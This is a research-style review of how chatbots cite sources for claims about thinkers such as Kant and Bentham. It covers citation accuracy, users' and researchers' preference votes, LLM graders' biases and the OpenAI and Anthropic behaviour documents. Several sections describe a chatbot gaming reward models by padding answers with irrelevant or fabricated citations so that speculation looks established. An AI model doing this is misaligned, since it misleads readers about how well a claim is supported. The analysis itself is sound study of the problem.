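Counting invalid references in philosophy would also require a different rule. Kant's essay on lying has appeared in English both as *On a Supposed Right to Tell Lies from Benevolent Motives* and as *On a supposed right to lie from philanthropy*. These titles are much less than 90% similar, so a program with only one of them in its database would count a correct reference to the other as invalid.

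The closest figure for the humanities comes from a study of research papers. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how far the share of untraceable references had risen above its level before language models became common. By August 2025, the share had risen by 1.91 percentage points on SSRN, a site for working papers in the social sciences, law and the humanities, and by 0.39 points on a similar site for mathematics, physics and computing. The SSRN figure may mostly reflect the social sciences, where rates were particularly high. The SSRN figure is also far below the rates for chatbots because human authors write many of the references and can remove bad ones.

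Zhao and colleagues also found that the real people credited in non-existent references had published 68.8% more than those credited in comparable real references. An invented article on Kant may therefore be credited to a leading Kant scholar, which would make it harder to spot.

### When it is reasonable to trust a citation

Few readers check citations, so it matters whether a citation alone is evidence that a claim is accurate. That depends on how much more often accurate claims have citations than inaccurate ones do.

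Suppose 60% of a chatbot's claims about Kant are accurate, and that it gives citations for 90% of the accurate claims and 30% of the inaccurate ones. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a claim with a citation is accurate is:

0.60 × 0.90 / (0.60 × 0.90 + 0.40 × 0.30) = 0.54 / 0.66 ≈ 82%

Readers are sensible to trust this chatbot more when it gives a citation. A missing citation is even more informative, since only 0.06 / 0.34, or about 18%, of the claims without one are accurate.

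Suppose the chatbot's developers train it to cite something almost every time, so that 95% of accurate claims and 95% of inaccurate ones have citations. The probability that a cited claim is accurate is then 0.57 / 0.95, or 60%, which is where we started. The answers look more scholarly, but whether a claim has a citation no longer helps the reader judge its accuracy.

How much a citation should raise trust depends on the likelihood ratio, the share of accurate claims that have citations divided by the share of inaccurate claims that do. It is 3 in the first example and 1 in the second. Ding and colleagues estimated that valid citations raised trust by about 4 points out of 100. If we treat trust ratings as probabilities, which is a stretch, a ratio of only about 1.2 would justify a rise from 60% to 64%. So the small average effect could be reasonable, but only if accurate claims are slightly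 more likely than inaccurate ones to have citations.

It isn't clear that an AI's references and quotations are wrong. Amani and colleagues had a language model score the factual accuracy of answers from 1 to 5, both for prompts where the AI chose to search and for prompts where it didn't. They also turned search off and repeated the prompts where the AI had chosen to search.

| Model | Chose to search | Same prompts, search off | Chose not to search |
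|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 | 3.50 | 2.81 | 3.97 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.29 | 3.41 | 4.36 |
| Grok 4.3 | 3.81 | 3.30 | 4.42 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 3.13 | 2.50 | 3.85 |

Searching improved accuracy for three of the four models. But the answers that used search were less accurate than the ones that didn't, presumably because the models searched when the questions were hard. Links mostly come with searching, so across a chatbot's answers, citations could even be more common with inaccurate claims than with accurate ones, which would put the likelihood ratio below 1. If citations accompanied 50% of accurate claims and 70% of inaccurate ones, for example, a citation would lower the probability of accuracy from 60% to about 52%. The accuracy scores are rough. In a check of 30 answers, the automatic score was within one point of the typical human score only 67% of the time.

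Within an answer, claims that the cited pages support seem to be more accurate. ChatGPT's claims averaged 3.47 for accuracy when the citation directly after them supported them, and 2.84 when none of the pages it had found did. Part of that gap may come from the scoring, because the model that judged accuracy could search the web and could more easily confirm claims that web pages support.

Even when every claim has a citation, checking the sources can be worth the effort, because readers can't tell whether a source supports a claim without opening it. Suppose the cited sources support 75% of the accurate claims and 25% of the inaccurate ones. An accurate claim is then three times as likely to be supported as an inaccurate one. If a claim initially has a 60% probability of being accurate, that probability rises to 82% when the source supports it and falls to 33% when it doesn't.

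This reasoning works best for claims about the documented record. When extrapolating, a chatbot could cite Kant's 1797 essay just as easily to claim that he would have opposed undercover policing as to claim that he would have allowed it. If it is equally likely to cite the essay for either claim, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the citation is no evidence for either. Reading the essay wouldn't help much, since it doesn't settle the question.

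## Do users and automatic graders favour answers that look scholarly?

Ordinary users tend to favour answers with more citations, and irrelevant citations are associated with winning votes about as strongly as supporting ones. Researchers favour citations that support the answer, and in one analysis they preferred fewer citations overall. Language models that grade answers are also influenced by how a reference list looks, though not in quite the same way as people. Most of this evidence is correlational, and none of it comes from tests of claims about historical thinkers.

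### From votes to rankings and training

Suppose a website shows a user two anonymous answers about Kant and asks which is better. One vote says little, so the site combines thousands of them to rank the chatbots. The usual method is the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each chatbot a strength s:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B))

A wins 50% of the time if the strengths are equal and 57% of the time if its strength is 0.28 higher. The site chooses the strengths that make the votes most probable. It often converts them to Elo points, the scale used for chess players, by multiplying by about 174.

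To find out whether voters favour a feature such as citations, researchers add a term for it:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B + γz))

Here z is how much more of the feature A's answer has than B's, and γ is the feature's coefficient. If γ is positive, answers with more of the feature win more often than expected from the chatbots' strengths.

Developers use nearly the same formula in training. They fit a reward model, a language model that scores single answers, to give the answers people chose higher scores than the ones they rejected. They then train the chatbot to write answers that score well. The reward model learns from which answers people chose, usually without any record of why they chose them.

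### What ordinary users vote for

*Search Arena* collected 12,652 votes between March and May 2025. Visitors asked their own questions, read answers from two anonymous chatbots with web search, and picked the answer they preferred. For about 800 conversations, a language model split the answers into claims, compared each claim with the page cited for it, and labelled the citation as supporting, irrelevant or contradicting.

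| Feature of the answer | Coefficient | Chance of winning with a one-unit advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.334 | 58% |
| Number of citations | 0.209 | 55% |
| Number of supporting citations | 0.29 | 57% |
| Number of irrelevant citations | 0.27 | 57% |

The last column assumes two equally strong chatbots. One unit is a step on the study's normalised scale, not one extra citation. On the Elo scale, a coefficient of 0.27 equals about 47 points, just under the 51-point gap between the first and fifth chatbots in the study's ranking. Contradicting citations had no significant effect.

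These figures are correlations, since nobody added citations to an answer or took them away. Longer answers have more room for citations, and the researchers seem to have estimated the effects of length and citations separately. A chatbot that searches more also finds more information to include and more sources to cite. One version of Perplexity's Sonar Pro that retrieved more material won 63.9% of its contests, compared with 57.6% for a version that retrieved less. Voters may have liked the fuller answers and barely noticed the citations. The randomised trust experiments avoid this problem and found only small effects.

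The researchers found invented connections, loosely related sources and inferences that went slightly beyond the content of the cited page among the examples of irrelevant citations they examined. Citing Kant's essay on lying to support a verdict on undercover policing would be a similar case.

However, the instructions had no label for a page that is related to the claim but doesn't support it, because "irrelevant" was only for claims with no relevance at all to the page. Some of those citations may have been labelled "supporting", which would make the two coefficients look more alike than they should.

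The number of citations mattered most for requests for analysis, such as a question about the strategic implications of the Cuban Missile Crisis, and had no significant effect for requests for practical guidance. A question about what Kant would think of undercover policing is a request for analysis, so answers to it may be especially prone to this effect. The result seems to conflict with Łajewska and Balog's finding that people largely ignored sources when a question was subjective. But their study measured trust rather than preference, and many analytical questions are not purely subjective because some answers are better than others.

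Users didn't particularly favour scholarly sources. They slightly preferred answers that cited technical sites such as Stack Overflow (0.073), blogs and forums (0.061) or social media (0.057), and slightly disfavoured answers that cited Wikipedia (−0.071). Many of the questions were about products, markets and entertainment, where a recent forum post may be more useful than an encyclopedia. Users asking about Kant might want different sources, but the study doesn't test that.

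There is even less evidence about hedges and tone. In one comparison, on questions that required combining information, answers from a chatbot with search stated limitations or caveats more often than answers without search (71.7% against 52.2%). Users preferred the answers with search, but the preference was not statistically significant, and they could easily have been responding to the information instead of the caveats.

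### What researchers vote for

*SciArena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar site for questions about scientific literature. The site has collected 20,832 votes, and the 102 researchers in its first phase had each published at least two peer-reviewed papers. Their fields included the humanities and social sciences, and one question asked about new trends in digital philology. Both chatbots received the same 30 extracts from papers, and the site removed bold type and bullet points from their answers and standardised the citation format.

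An answer with a one-unit advantage in supporting citations has a 54% chance of winning (coefficient 0.155). The chance is 46% when the advantage is in citations that are irrelevant or contradict the answer (−0.154). The total number of citations hardly mattered (0.039, or 51%).

Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, reanalysed 12,249 of the SciArena pairs. They adjusted for the length of the answers, how much unique content each had, which chatbots wrote them and what kind of question they answered. An answer whose lead in citations was one standard deviation larger was about 3.5 percentage points *less* likely to win. The same increase in the diversity of citations made it 1.8 points more likely to win, though that estimate is only just significant. The measure of diversity is:

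diversity = −Σ p log₂ p

where p is the share of an answer's citations that go to each source. An answer about Kant that cites four works twice each scores 2. An answer that cites his 1797 essay seven times and Timmermann once has the same number of citations but scores only 0.54.

Because the analysis includes both the number of citations and their diversity, the 3.5-point penalty applies to extra citations that don't add diversity, such as another reference to the 1797 essay. This may explain part of the conflict with SciArena's slightly positive coefficient, which doesn't separate new sources from repeated ones. It can't explain the whole conflict, because an answer that gained one standard deviation on both measures would still lose about 1.8 points.

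The second dataset, ResearchQA, has only 169 usable pairs, judged by 31 annotators with doctoral-level expertise. Diversity raised an answer's chance of winning by 11.7 points, while more citations lowered it by 6.5. Judges also penalised mismatched references, which are numbered citations with no entry in the reference list or entries with no citation in the text. One standard deviation more of these lowered an answer's chance of winning by 10.1 points.

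That penalty is sensible, but readers can spot a mismatch without opening any of the sources. It shows that the judges disliked untidy references, not that they checked whether the sources support the claims. A chatbot could avoid the penalty by inventing a complete and consistent reference list.

*OmniScientist* (2025) describes ScienceArena, a site separate from SciArena where people vote on anonymous outputs from automated research systems, and concludes that citation matters for literature reviews. This needn't contradict the SciArena result. Finding relevant papers is a large part of writing a literature review, so more references may reflect a more thorough search. In SciArena, both chatbots started from the same extracts, so an extra citation couldn't show that one had searched better.

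### Why the votes differ

The obvious explanation is expertise. A researcher can often tell from a title that a paper has nothing to do with the claim, while most Search Arena users probably had to trust the citation. If so, a Kant scholar, unlike a first-year student, would mark down an answer that cited the 1797 essay for a verdict on undercover policing.

But the studies differ in too many other ways to confirm this:

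| | Search Arena | SciArena |
|---|---|---|
| Voters | Members of the public | Mostly or entirely researchers |
| Questions | Anything | Scientific literature |
| Sources | Each chatbot searched the web | The same extracts for both chatbots |
| Formatting | Left as the chatbots wrote it | Standardised |
| Irrelevant and contradicting citations | Counted separately | Counted together |

The difference in sources could matter as much as the difference in voters. When each chatbot searches for its own sources, citations of any kind may be a sign of a more thorough answer. That signal mostly disappears when the sources are the same, and an irrelevant citation is then more clearly a mistake.

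The choice of statistical method also matters. Zhao and colleagues' coefficient for the number of citations is slightly positive, while Hou and colleagues' estimate is negative, even though both use votes from the same site. Search Arena users appear to like extra citations and researchers appear to dislike them, but this difference may come from the statistical methods rather than the voters.

The contrast over irrelevant citations is harder to dismiss, because the coefficients are 0.27 for the public and −0.154 for specialists. Careless voting by the public wouldn't explain it, since random votes push a coefficient towards zero and the public's is the farther from zero. Expertise probably explains some of the gap. Measuring how much would require showing the same pairs of answers to both groups, with the citations assigned at random.

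For questions about Kant, the public's votes are probably the better guide, because specialists have less need to ask a chatbot about him and most people who do ask are not specialists.

### Language models as graders

Expert votes are expensive, so developers often ask a language model to choose the better answer. Hou and colleagues gave the SciArena pairs to four such graders and instructed them to consider relevance, accuracy, clarity and the appropriate use of citations. The graders saw the answers but couldn't open the sources. The table shows how many percentage points an answer's chance of winning rose with a one-standard-deviation increase in each feature.

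| Grader | Diversity of citations | Number of citations | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | +1.78 | −3.55 | −1.21 (not significant) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +7.47 | −2.07 | +10.13 |
| Gemma 3 27B | +5.15 | +1.41 (not significant) | +11.07 |
| Qwen3 30B | +6.18 | −0.44 (not significant) | +9.35 |
| Skywork-Critic 70B | +7.04 | −12.82 | −0.04 (not significant) |

All four graders favoured diverse citations more strongly than the researchers did, and three also favoured longer answers. They disagreed about the number of citations. On the ResearchQA pairs, none significantly penalised mismatched references, even though these are visible in the text and the human judges did penalise them.

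Hou and colleagues also ran an experiment, which gives stronger evidence than the correlations. They altered only the reference list of one answer in each ResearchQA pair. Scrambling the words in the titles, replacing the publication years with wrong past years, and replacing them with future years each made all four graders less likely to choose the answer, by 5.9 to 20.1 points.

This is partly reassuring, because the graders marked down references that looked wrong. But they took off more points for wrong past years than for future years, which are obviously impossible. Scores fell least when the researchers swapped the web addresses so that each title linked to a different work. The drop was only 2 to 4 points, and it was significant for just two of the graders. A reader who followed the links would find this the most serious fault of the four.

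The experiment didn't include a reference that was real and correctly described but irrelevant to the claim, so we can't tell whether these graders would reward an answer for citing Kant's essay in support of a point that isn't in it. A grader without the text of the essay would have to rely on memory.

Stronger graders may do better, but they are still a poor substitute for specialists. When Zhao and colleagues tested a range of models on 2,000 SciArena pairs, the best, OpenAI's o3, agreed with the researchers' votes 65.1% of the time, against 50% for guessing. In a separate check, a second researcher from a similar field agreed with the first 82% of the time. The models tested date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones could agree with researchers more often.

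### True and false claims with made-up citations

Khurana, Ramana RN and Kumar (2026), in *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias*, varied accuracy and citations independently, as a good test of human readers would. Their benchmark, AuthorityBench, pairs true and false claims about general knowledge, science, law and medicine with real and fabricated citations. They gave the claims to seven models and had another model decide whether each response contained a factual error. No model chose between two answers, so the study is only indirect evidence about graders.

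Adding fabricated citations to true claims raised the error rate in all seven models, by between 3.2 percentage points for DeepSeek V3.2 and 22.3 for Llama 3.1 8B. Real citations also raised errors on true claims in six of the seven. The models therefore did not simply defer to citations, since that would have made them more likely to accept true claims and reduced their errors.

Fabricated citations reduced errors on false claims in Llama 3.1 8B, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT 5.4 mini, increased them in two Gemma models and Phi-4 Mini, and made little difference to DeepSeek V3.2.

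Khurana and colleagues describe the errors on true claims as a failure of reasoning under pressure from authority. For the first three models, suspicion seems a better explanation. A model that became more doubtful of any claim with a strange citation would reject more false claims and more true ones, as these three did. In terms of the trust model, the citation would lower trust whether or not the claim was accurate. The Gemma and Phi models fit neither explanation well, since they made more errors on both kinds of claim.

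Khurana and colleagues also say that every model did worst on true claims with a fabricated citation, but by their own figures, two of the seven did worse on false claims with no citation. Gemma 3 4B made errors on 24% of the true claims with a fabricated citation and 42% of the false claims with no citation. For DeepSeek V3.2, the figures were 16% and 19%.

A made-up article had about the same effect whether it was attributed to a famous journal or an obscure one. The position of the citation mattered more. Opening with "According to" and the source was among the two riskiest formats for five of the seven models, while giving only an author and year was the safest for six. A grader's verdict on a claim about Kant might also depend on where the citation appears, but nobody has tested that.

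### From preferences to a chatbot's behaviour

The studies support only part of the common worry that people vote for scholarly-looking answers and that training on these votes then teaches chatbots to produce more of them.

| Step | Status |
|---|---|
| Winning answers differ from losing ones in their citations | Shown, as a correlation |
| Citations and length affect a chatbot's place in the rankings | Partly shown: Search Arena scores moved closer together after adjustment for length, citations and types of source |
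| Damaging a reference list changes a grader's choice | Shown by experiment for four models |
| A reward model trained on users' votes learns to favour irrelevant citations | Inferred |
| A chatbot trained with that reward model adds more of them | Inferred |

The fourth step could happen even if voters ignore citations. Suppose users like thorough answers, and thorough answers happen to have more citations of every kind. A reward model may learn that citations predict a win, and the chatbot can then raise its score by adding citations without being more thorough. Hou and colleagues make the same point about graders, which can come to rely on a feature whether or not it caused people's preferences.

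Training could also turn a slight preference into a strong tendency. In the standard theory, a setting β controls how closely the chatbot must stay to its original behaviour. If two versions of an answer differ in reward by r, ideal training multiplies the odds of the higher-scoring version over the other by e^(r/β).

Suppose that, before training, a chatbot is equally likely to give either of two answers about Kant that differ only in how many irrelevant citations they contain. Suppose also that the reward model scores the answer with more of them 0.27 higher, treating Search Arena's coefficient as causal. With β at 0.1, a typical value, the odds of the chatbot giving that answer after training would be e^2.7, or about 15 to 1. It would give that answer 94% of the time, although voters would choose it only 57% of the time. With the researchers' coefficient of −0.154, the chatbot would give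 it 18% of the time.

In practice, developers combine many sources of training data, and they can penalise unsupported citations directly. Not all reward models favour citations. Skywork-Critic, the only one of Hou and colleagues' four graders trained specifically for grading, had by far the strongest preference for fewer citations.

A direct test would be to train two copies of the same chatbot, one on votes from the public and the other on votes from specialists, and ask both about Kant. If the worry is justified, the copy trained on public votes should cite more sources that don't support its claims.

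## Can rules of good scholarship make speculation about a thinker look established?

Rules of good scholarship can probably make speculation about a thinker look established, especially when a chatbot follows only the parts that are easy to see. If the rules require sources and caution, the chatbot can cite a real passage on a related subject, add one hedge, and still make a guess about Bentham look like something he wrote. Nobody appears to have tested this whole process in an experiment, though there is evidence for parts of it.

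### What the rules require

AI companies publish documents describing how their chatbots should behave. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) tells the model to describe the significant views on a disputed topic fairly, especially those with support from reliable sources, and to provide citations "when appropriate". This is much weaker than requiring a source for every claim.

OpenAI wants the model to express uncertainty whenever that would, or should, affect what the user does. It gives historical counterfactuals as an example of questions with no definitive answer. These include most questions about what Kant or Bentham would say today. The model should normally use everyday phrases such as "I think" instead of percentages. If it is unsure about a large part of its answer, it can put a qualifier near that part or at the end.

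OpenAI also ranks the possible outcomes. A confident right answer is best, followed by a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. Suppose these outcomes score 2, 1, 0, −1 and −4 (the numbers are invented), and the model's answer has a probability p of being right. The expected scores are:

Hedged answer: p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

Confident answer: 2p − 4(1 − p) = 6p − 4

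With these scores, the model should give no answer if p is below 50%, hedge if it is between 50% and 75%, and be confident above that. But the grader has to know which answers are right, which is impossible for many extrapolations. A grader who gave such claims the benefit of the doubt would award 2 points for a confident guess about Bentham and only 1 for a hedged guess. Training on those scores could make a chatbot most confident on questions where nobody can correct it.

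OpenAI updated the document in August 2026, partly to clarify how models should handle false or unsupported premises, according to its *Model Release Notes*. That could matter for a question like "Why was Bentham a vegan?", whose premise the record doesn't support.

*Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026) reports that Anthropic released its equivalent in January 2026 and uses it directly in training, including to rank responses. *Claude's Constitution* asks the company's chatbot not to convey more or less confidence than it has, and not to create false impressions through selective emphasis or misleading implication. Even an accurate quotation can create a false impression if the chatbot leaves out a nearby sentence that points the other way. Constant hedging isn't a safe alternative, because Anthropic also considers it dishonest to give deliberately vague answers to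 avoid controversy.

Anthropic generally prefers good judgement to strict rules, because following a rule rigidly can lead to poor results where it doesn't serve its purpose. It gives the example of a chatbot trained to recommend professional help whenever emotional topics come up, even when this isn't in the person's interest. Such a chatbot might learn to care more about covering itself than about the person. By the same reasoning, a chatbot trained to always cite something might learn that its answers only need to look defensible. This is conjecture, but it fits the worry about training in the previous section.

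Both documents describe how the companies intend their AI to behave. Anthropic acknowledges that its chatbot might not always behave as described, and OpenAI calls its document an outline of "intended model behavior".

The American Historical Association published its *Guiding Principles for Artificial Intelligence in History Education* in 2025. Ruchniewicz's *AI w edukacji historycznej* describes it as the first document of its kind from a major professional association. It covers teaching, and a separate committee deals with research. The association warns that AI "introduces a false sense of certainty where uncertainty exists", and describes chatbots' simulated conversations with historical figures as fabrications based on statistical patterns.

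The American Historical Association's rules on sources are stricter than OpenAI's. It says course outlines should affirm the obligation to cite all sources, including AI-generated material. Its model policy, which teachers can adapt, lets students ask AI for a starter bibliography if they check every reference and search elsewhere too, but they must never put an AI-generated reference in a footnote without checking the original. The same policy lets them use AI to fix the formatting of their footnotes without acknowledging it. This is harmless if they have read the sources, but it means a neatly formatted footnote is not evidence that they have.

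### The argument step by step

The rules could make a guess look established in five steps.

1. **A rule or a user asks for sources.** This clearly happens, though OpenAI's rule leaves room for judgement. Such requests can matter a lot, since the models Naser tested gave no formal citations unless asked. Chatbots with web search often add links anyway.
2. **No source states what the thinker would say.** This is nearly true by definition for an extrapolation. A modern scholar may have published a verdict, as Varden did about the Nazi soldier, but citing her shows only what she thinks follows from Kant's principles.
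3. **The chatbot cites the nearest passage.** There is partial evidence for this, since the cited pages in Seo and colleagues' audit often didn't contain the claim. The audit didn't show why. One plausible reason is that search tools look for text on the same subject, whether or not it agrees with the answer. A researcher could test this by asking a chatbot to argue for opposite verdicts and checking whether it cites the same passage for both.
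4. **The reader takes the passage as support for the conclusion.** The evidence is indirect. Random and irrelevant citations seem to raise trust a little, but nobody appears to have tested a genuine passage by the right thinker on nearly the right subject. I would expect such a passage to be more convincing than a random web page, but that is conjecture.
5. **A general hedge does not show which sentence is the guess.** This is true of the wording itself, since "some of this is uncertain" doesn't identify any sentence. Whether readers then trust the guess too much is conjecture.

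A simple calculation shows how the general hedge could mislead. Suppose an answer about Bentham has ten sentences. Nine report the record and each has a 95% chance of being right, while the tenth is an extrapolation with a 40% chance. The average is:

(9 × 0.95 + 0.40) / 10 = 0.895

If a hedge at the end led readers to expect about 90% of the sentences to be right, it would be well calibrated for the answer as a whole. But readers who applied that figure to each sentence would overestimate the chance that the extrapolation is right by about 50 percentage points and underestimate the chance for each of the other sentences by about 5.

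### Would Bentham be vegan today?

Jeremy Bentham, the English founder of modern utilitarianism, published *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* in 1789. Advocates for animals often quote a long footnote in chapter XVII, where he considers what could justify laws that protect people but abandon animals to anyone who wants to torment them. He rejects the number of legs and hairy skin as reasons, and concludes that the question is "Can they suffer?" rather than whether they can reason or talk.

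Earlier in the same footnote, Bentham defends eating animals. "If the being eaten were all", he writes, there would be very good reason to let us eat the ones we like, because "we are the better for it, and they are never the worse". He argues that animals do not dread the future as we do, and that the death we give them usually is, and always can be, quicker and less painful than the one they would meet in nature. But he sees no reason to let us torment them.

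A chatbot that cites this footnote to show that Bentham would be vegan is therefore citing a passage that defends eating meat. The citation would be valid and the quotation could be exact, so a reader who looked up only the famous question would find nothing wrong.

The claim about veganism could still be right, because Bentham's defence of eating animals starts with an "if". Being eaten is not all that happens to an animal that spends its life in a cramped shed. Someone could argue for the vegan conclusion like this:

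- Animal suffering matters in itself, as Bentham held.
- Modern farming causes a great deal of it.
- People can live well without animal products, so the benefit of eating them doesn't justify the suffering.
- The right response is to give up all animal products.

Only the opening premise comes from the footnote. The claims about modern farming and diets depend on facts Bentham couldn't have known, and the final claim is the hardest to attribute to him. His remarks about quick deaths would support improving farms at least as well as abolishing them. The footnote is also about what the law should permit, since "suffered to eat" meant "allowed to eat" in his English. Someone can refuse meat without wanting to ban it, or eat it while wanting stricter laws against cruelty.

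Bentham was also willing to weigh animals' pain against human benefits. In an 1825 letter to the *Morning Chronicle*, he accepted painful medical experiments on animals if they had a definite purpose and a fair prospect of benefiting people. So a chatbot could cite the footnote just as easily for the claim that he would buy free-range beef. As in the earlier Bayes example, this means the footnote isn't evidence for either claim.

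Here are four ways a chatbot could present the claim:

| Version | Wording |
|---|---|
| Bare assertion | Bentham would be vegan today. |
| With the citation | Bentham would be vegan today; see chapter XVII of *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation*. |
| With the citation and a hedge | Bentham would arguably be vegan today; see chapter XVII of *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation*. |
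| With record and inference separated | In a footnote to chapter XVII of *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation*, Bentham treats the capacity to suffer as the reason to protect animals. He also defends killing them for food, but not tormenting them. I infer that he would oppose farming that makes animals suffer for most of their lives. Whether he would give up all animal products is a guess, since he might have preferred kinder farms. |

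On its own, the citation adds a book and a chapter to the assertion, but no reasoning. "Arguably" makes the claim more cautious and roughly fits OpenAI's guidance on historical counterfactuals, but a reader could easily take it to mean that the footnote supports veganism and that scholars disagree about how strongly. The reader couldn't tell from the wording that the footnote contains a defence of eating meat.

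The separated version shows where the record ends and inference begins, but it also reaches a weaker conclusion and includes evidence that the other versions leave out. If readers trusted the vegan claim less after reading it, the reason could be the passage about meat rather than the separation. To find out, an experimenter would need another version that separates record from inference but omits that passage.

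### Does the thinker's prestige add authority?

A reader of the vegan claim can ask whether Bentham would have been vegan and whether veganism is right. His prestige could affect the two answers differently.

In *The Guru Effect* (2010), the cognitive scientist Dan Sperber argues that readers too often judge a text profound because they have failed to understand it. We normally expect people to tell us things that are worth the effort of understanding. When a respected author writes obscurely, readers assume that the text has a worthwhile meaning and work harder to find it. They may then take the difficulty as a sign of depth. Other people's admiration gives them another reason to trust the author, whose reputation can grow well beyond what the work deserves.

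Sperber's paper is theoretical and concerns what authors actually wrote. Applied to chatbots, it suggests that a reader who can't see how Kant's essay on lying leads to a verdict on undercover policing may assume Kant had a good reason, but would see the same gap in an unknown writer's argument as a mistake. If this is right, the effect should be stronger for Kant, who is hard to read, than for Bentham, whose footnote is fairly clear.

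Hoogeveen, Haaf and colleagues (2022) tested the effect of authority in *The Einstein effect provides global evidence for scientific source credibility effects and the influence of religiosity*. They showed 10,195 people in 24 countries meaningless but profound-sounding statements, attributed to either a scientist or a spiritual guru. In every country, people found the statements more credible when they were credited to the scientist, a difference their content couldn't have justified. The gap was smaller among more religious participants.

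This is good evidence that the supposed source of a statement affects whether people believe it, but it applies only partly to claims about thinkers. The experiment compared two kinds of authority, so it doesn't show how much a respected name adds compared with no name. It also measured whether people believed the statement, not whether they believed the attribution, which is what matters for a claim about Bentham. Someone who reads that Bentham would be vegan might think better of veganism without becoming any surer that he would be vegan.

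To separate the two, an experimenter could invent two eighteenth-century philosophers and attribute the same short text to both. Participants would read that one was among the most influential thinkers of the age and the other was little known. They would then see the same extrapolation from the text and rate how likely each philosopher was to have accepted it and how likely it was to be true. Real thinkers would be harder to use because people know more about famous ones and may have good reasons for believing some claims about them.

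### Is rigour really to blame?

A historian could object that the Bentham example breaks the rules of good scholarship, which require a citation to support the claim and a scholar to read all of any footnote they cite. A student who followed the American Historical Association's rule about checking the original would catch the mistake if they read the whole footnote, and Anthropic's rule against selective emphasis would forbid it. On this view, the problem is that rigour was only imitated, and the remedy is to be more rigorous.

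I think this is mostly right. No rule described above requires a chatbot to attach the nearest passage to a guess. But some parts of good scholarship are much easier to check than others. A program can count citations and hedges, but judging whether a passage supports a claim requires reading it and thinking about it. If developers reward the parts they can count, training may produce an imitation of good scholarship even when the written rules require the real thing. Scholars can make the same mistake themselves, as the debate about Marsilius showed. The practical question is therefore what happens when someone follows a rule only partway.

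### Would readers be better off without sources?

Another objection is that a misleading citation, though it raises trust in a bad claim, is better than no citation because it lets readers check the claim and reject it. A reader who sees only "Bentham would be vegan today" has no obvious place to look. With the citation, anyone can read the footnote and find the defence of eating meat, and a teacher who does so can correct a whole class.

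Whether a citation raises average trust in a false claim depends on how many readers check it. Suppose a share c of readers check, each losing L points of trust on average, and the rest gain b points from seeing the citation. The average change in trust is:

(1 − c)b − cL

With Ding and colleagues' estimates, b is about 4 points out of 100 and c is about 0.1, so the change is 3.6 − 0.1L. The citation lowers average trust in the false claim only if trust falls by more than 36 points on average among readers who check. Reading Bentham's whole footnote might lower someone's trust that much, but someone who stopped after finding "Can they suffer?" might trust the claim more than before.

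These figures are rough, and they leave out how citations help readers of true claims. They are a good reason to doubt that including a citation is enough to get an error corrected, but not a good reason to remove the citation. The chatbot could keep the reference to chapter XVII and use it to support a statement about the chapter.

### Is extrapolation a normal part of philosophy?

Philosophers could also object that working out what a past thinker's principles imply is a large part of their job, and that Rorty's rational reconstruction depends on it. Bentham invited something similar in the footnote, where he compares the treatment of animals with that of slaves and looks forward to a day when animals might acquire rights. If we could only repeat what he wrote about his own time, his principles would be of little use in ours. Some extrapolations are also very secure. We can conclude without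 a new document that Bentham would condemn torturing a dog with an electric shock for fun, and a chatbot that hedged this claim would be less accurate.

I agree with this, and I don't think it conflicts with the argument about scholarly rules. The problem is attributing a conclusion to the wrong person. The philosopher Peter Singer avoids this in *Animal Liberation* (1975). He uses Bentham's principle that suffering matters, but he also reports that Bentham defended eating animals and criticises Bentham's reasons. Readers can accept or reject Singer's argument without being misled about Bentham.

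It is harder to say what a chatbot should do when a user simply asks what Bentham would think. Anthropic allows its model to answer within a framework if the context makes the assumption clear. For example, the model can explain what a tarot card means without discussing whether tarot works. Anthropic also treats role-play as honest because both sides know the words don't express the chatbot's own views. The American Historical Association takes a harsher view of simulated conversations with historical figures. The two positions are compatible because role-play can be honest and still reconstruct the past poorly.

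"What would Bentham think?" is more ambiguous than a question about tarot. One user may want a lively argument in Bentham's style, another may want to know what the evidence about him supports, and a third may be using his name as shorthand for what utilitarians should think today. "Bentham would be vegan" could be a good opening for the first user, but it is badly overconfident as an answer to the second. For the third, the chatbot could skip Bentham's diet and argue about the ethics of animal farming.

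## What helps readers separate the record from speculation?

The best-supported remedy is to put the source passage next to the claim, so people can read it without following a link. People open these passages far more often than they open links, and a passage lets them check a claim about as well as a whole article does. However, the experiments used science news and fact-checks, where a source can settle the question. No source can settle an extrapolation beyond the record, and the main remedies for those claims are still proposals.

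To improve calibrated trust, a remedy has to widen the gap between how often readers accept accurate claims and how often they accept inaccurate ones. Lowering trust in all claims equally doesn't do this, so the drop in trust from Li and Aral's highlighting was not in itself an improvement. Telling people whether an answer was right worked very well in the study by Warren, Eser and colleagues, but this isn't possible for most extrapolations because nobody knows whether they are right.

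### Sources, explanations and contradictions

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Vaughan and colleagues asked 308 Americans eight factual questions each, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. An AI called Theta got half of them wrong. Its answers came alone, with an explanation, with links to three sources, or with both. The table shows how often people gave the same answer as Theta.

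| Shown with Theta's answer | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11.0 points |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −4.6 points |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | +5.2 points |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | +3.0 points |

The first difference is negative because the researchers chose questions that most people in a pilot got wrong, so Theta's wrong answers tended to sound more plausible than its right ones. Sources alone improved the difference by 16 points, mostly by making people reject wrong answers. Explanations made people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers.

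This seems to conflict with the earlier experiments, in which even bad citations may have raised trust a little. One reason is that these sources were real, relevant and mostly accurate. Another is what the studies measured. When Theta was wrong and gave no explanation, adding sources raised people's rating of its justification from 2.81 to 3.90 out of 7, even though fewer of them accepted its answer. If the researchers had used only rating scales, they might have concluded that sources made wrong answers more convincing. Ding and colleagues and Li and Aral relied mainly on such scales, so their results may poorly predict whether people act on what they read.

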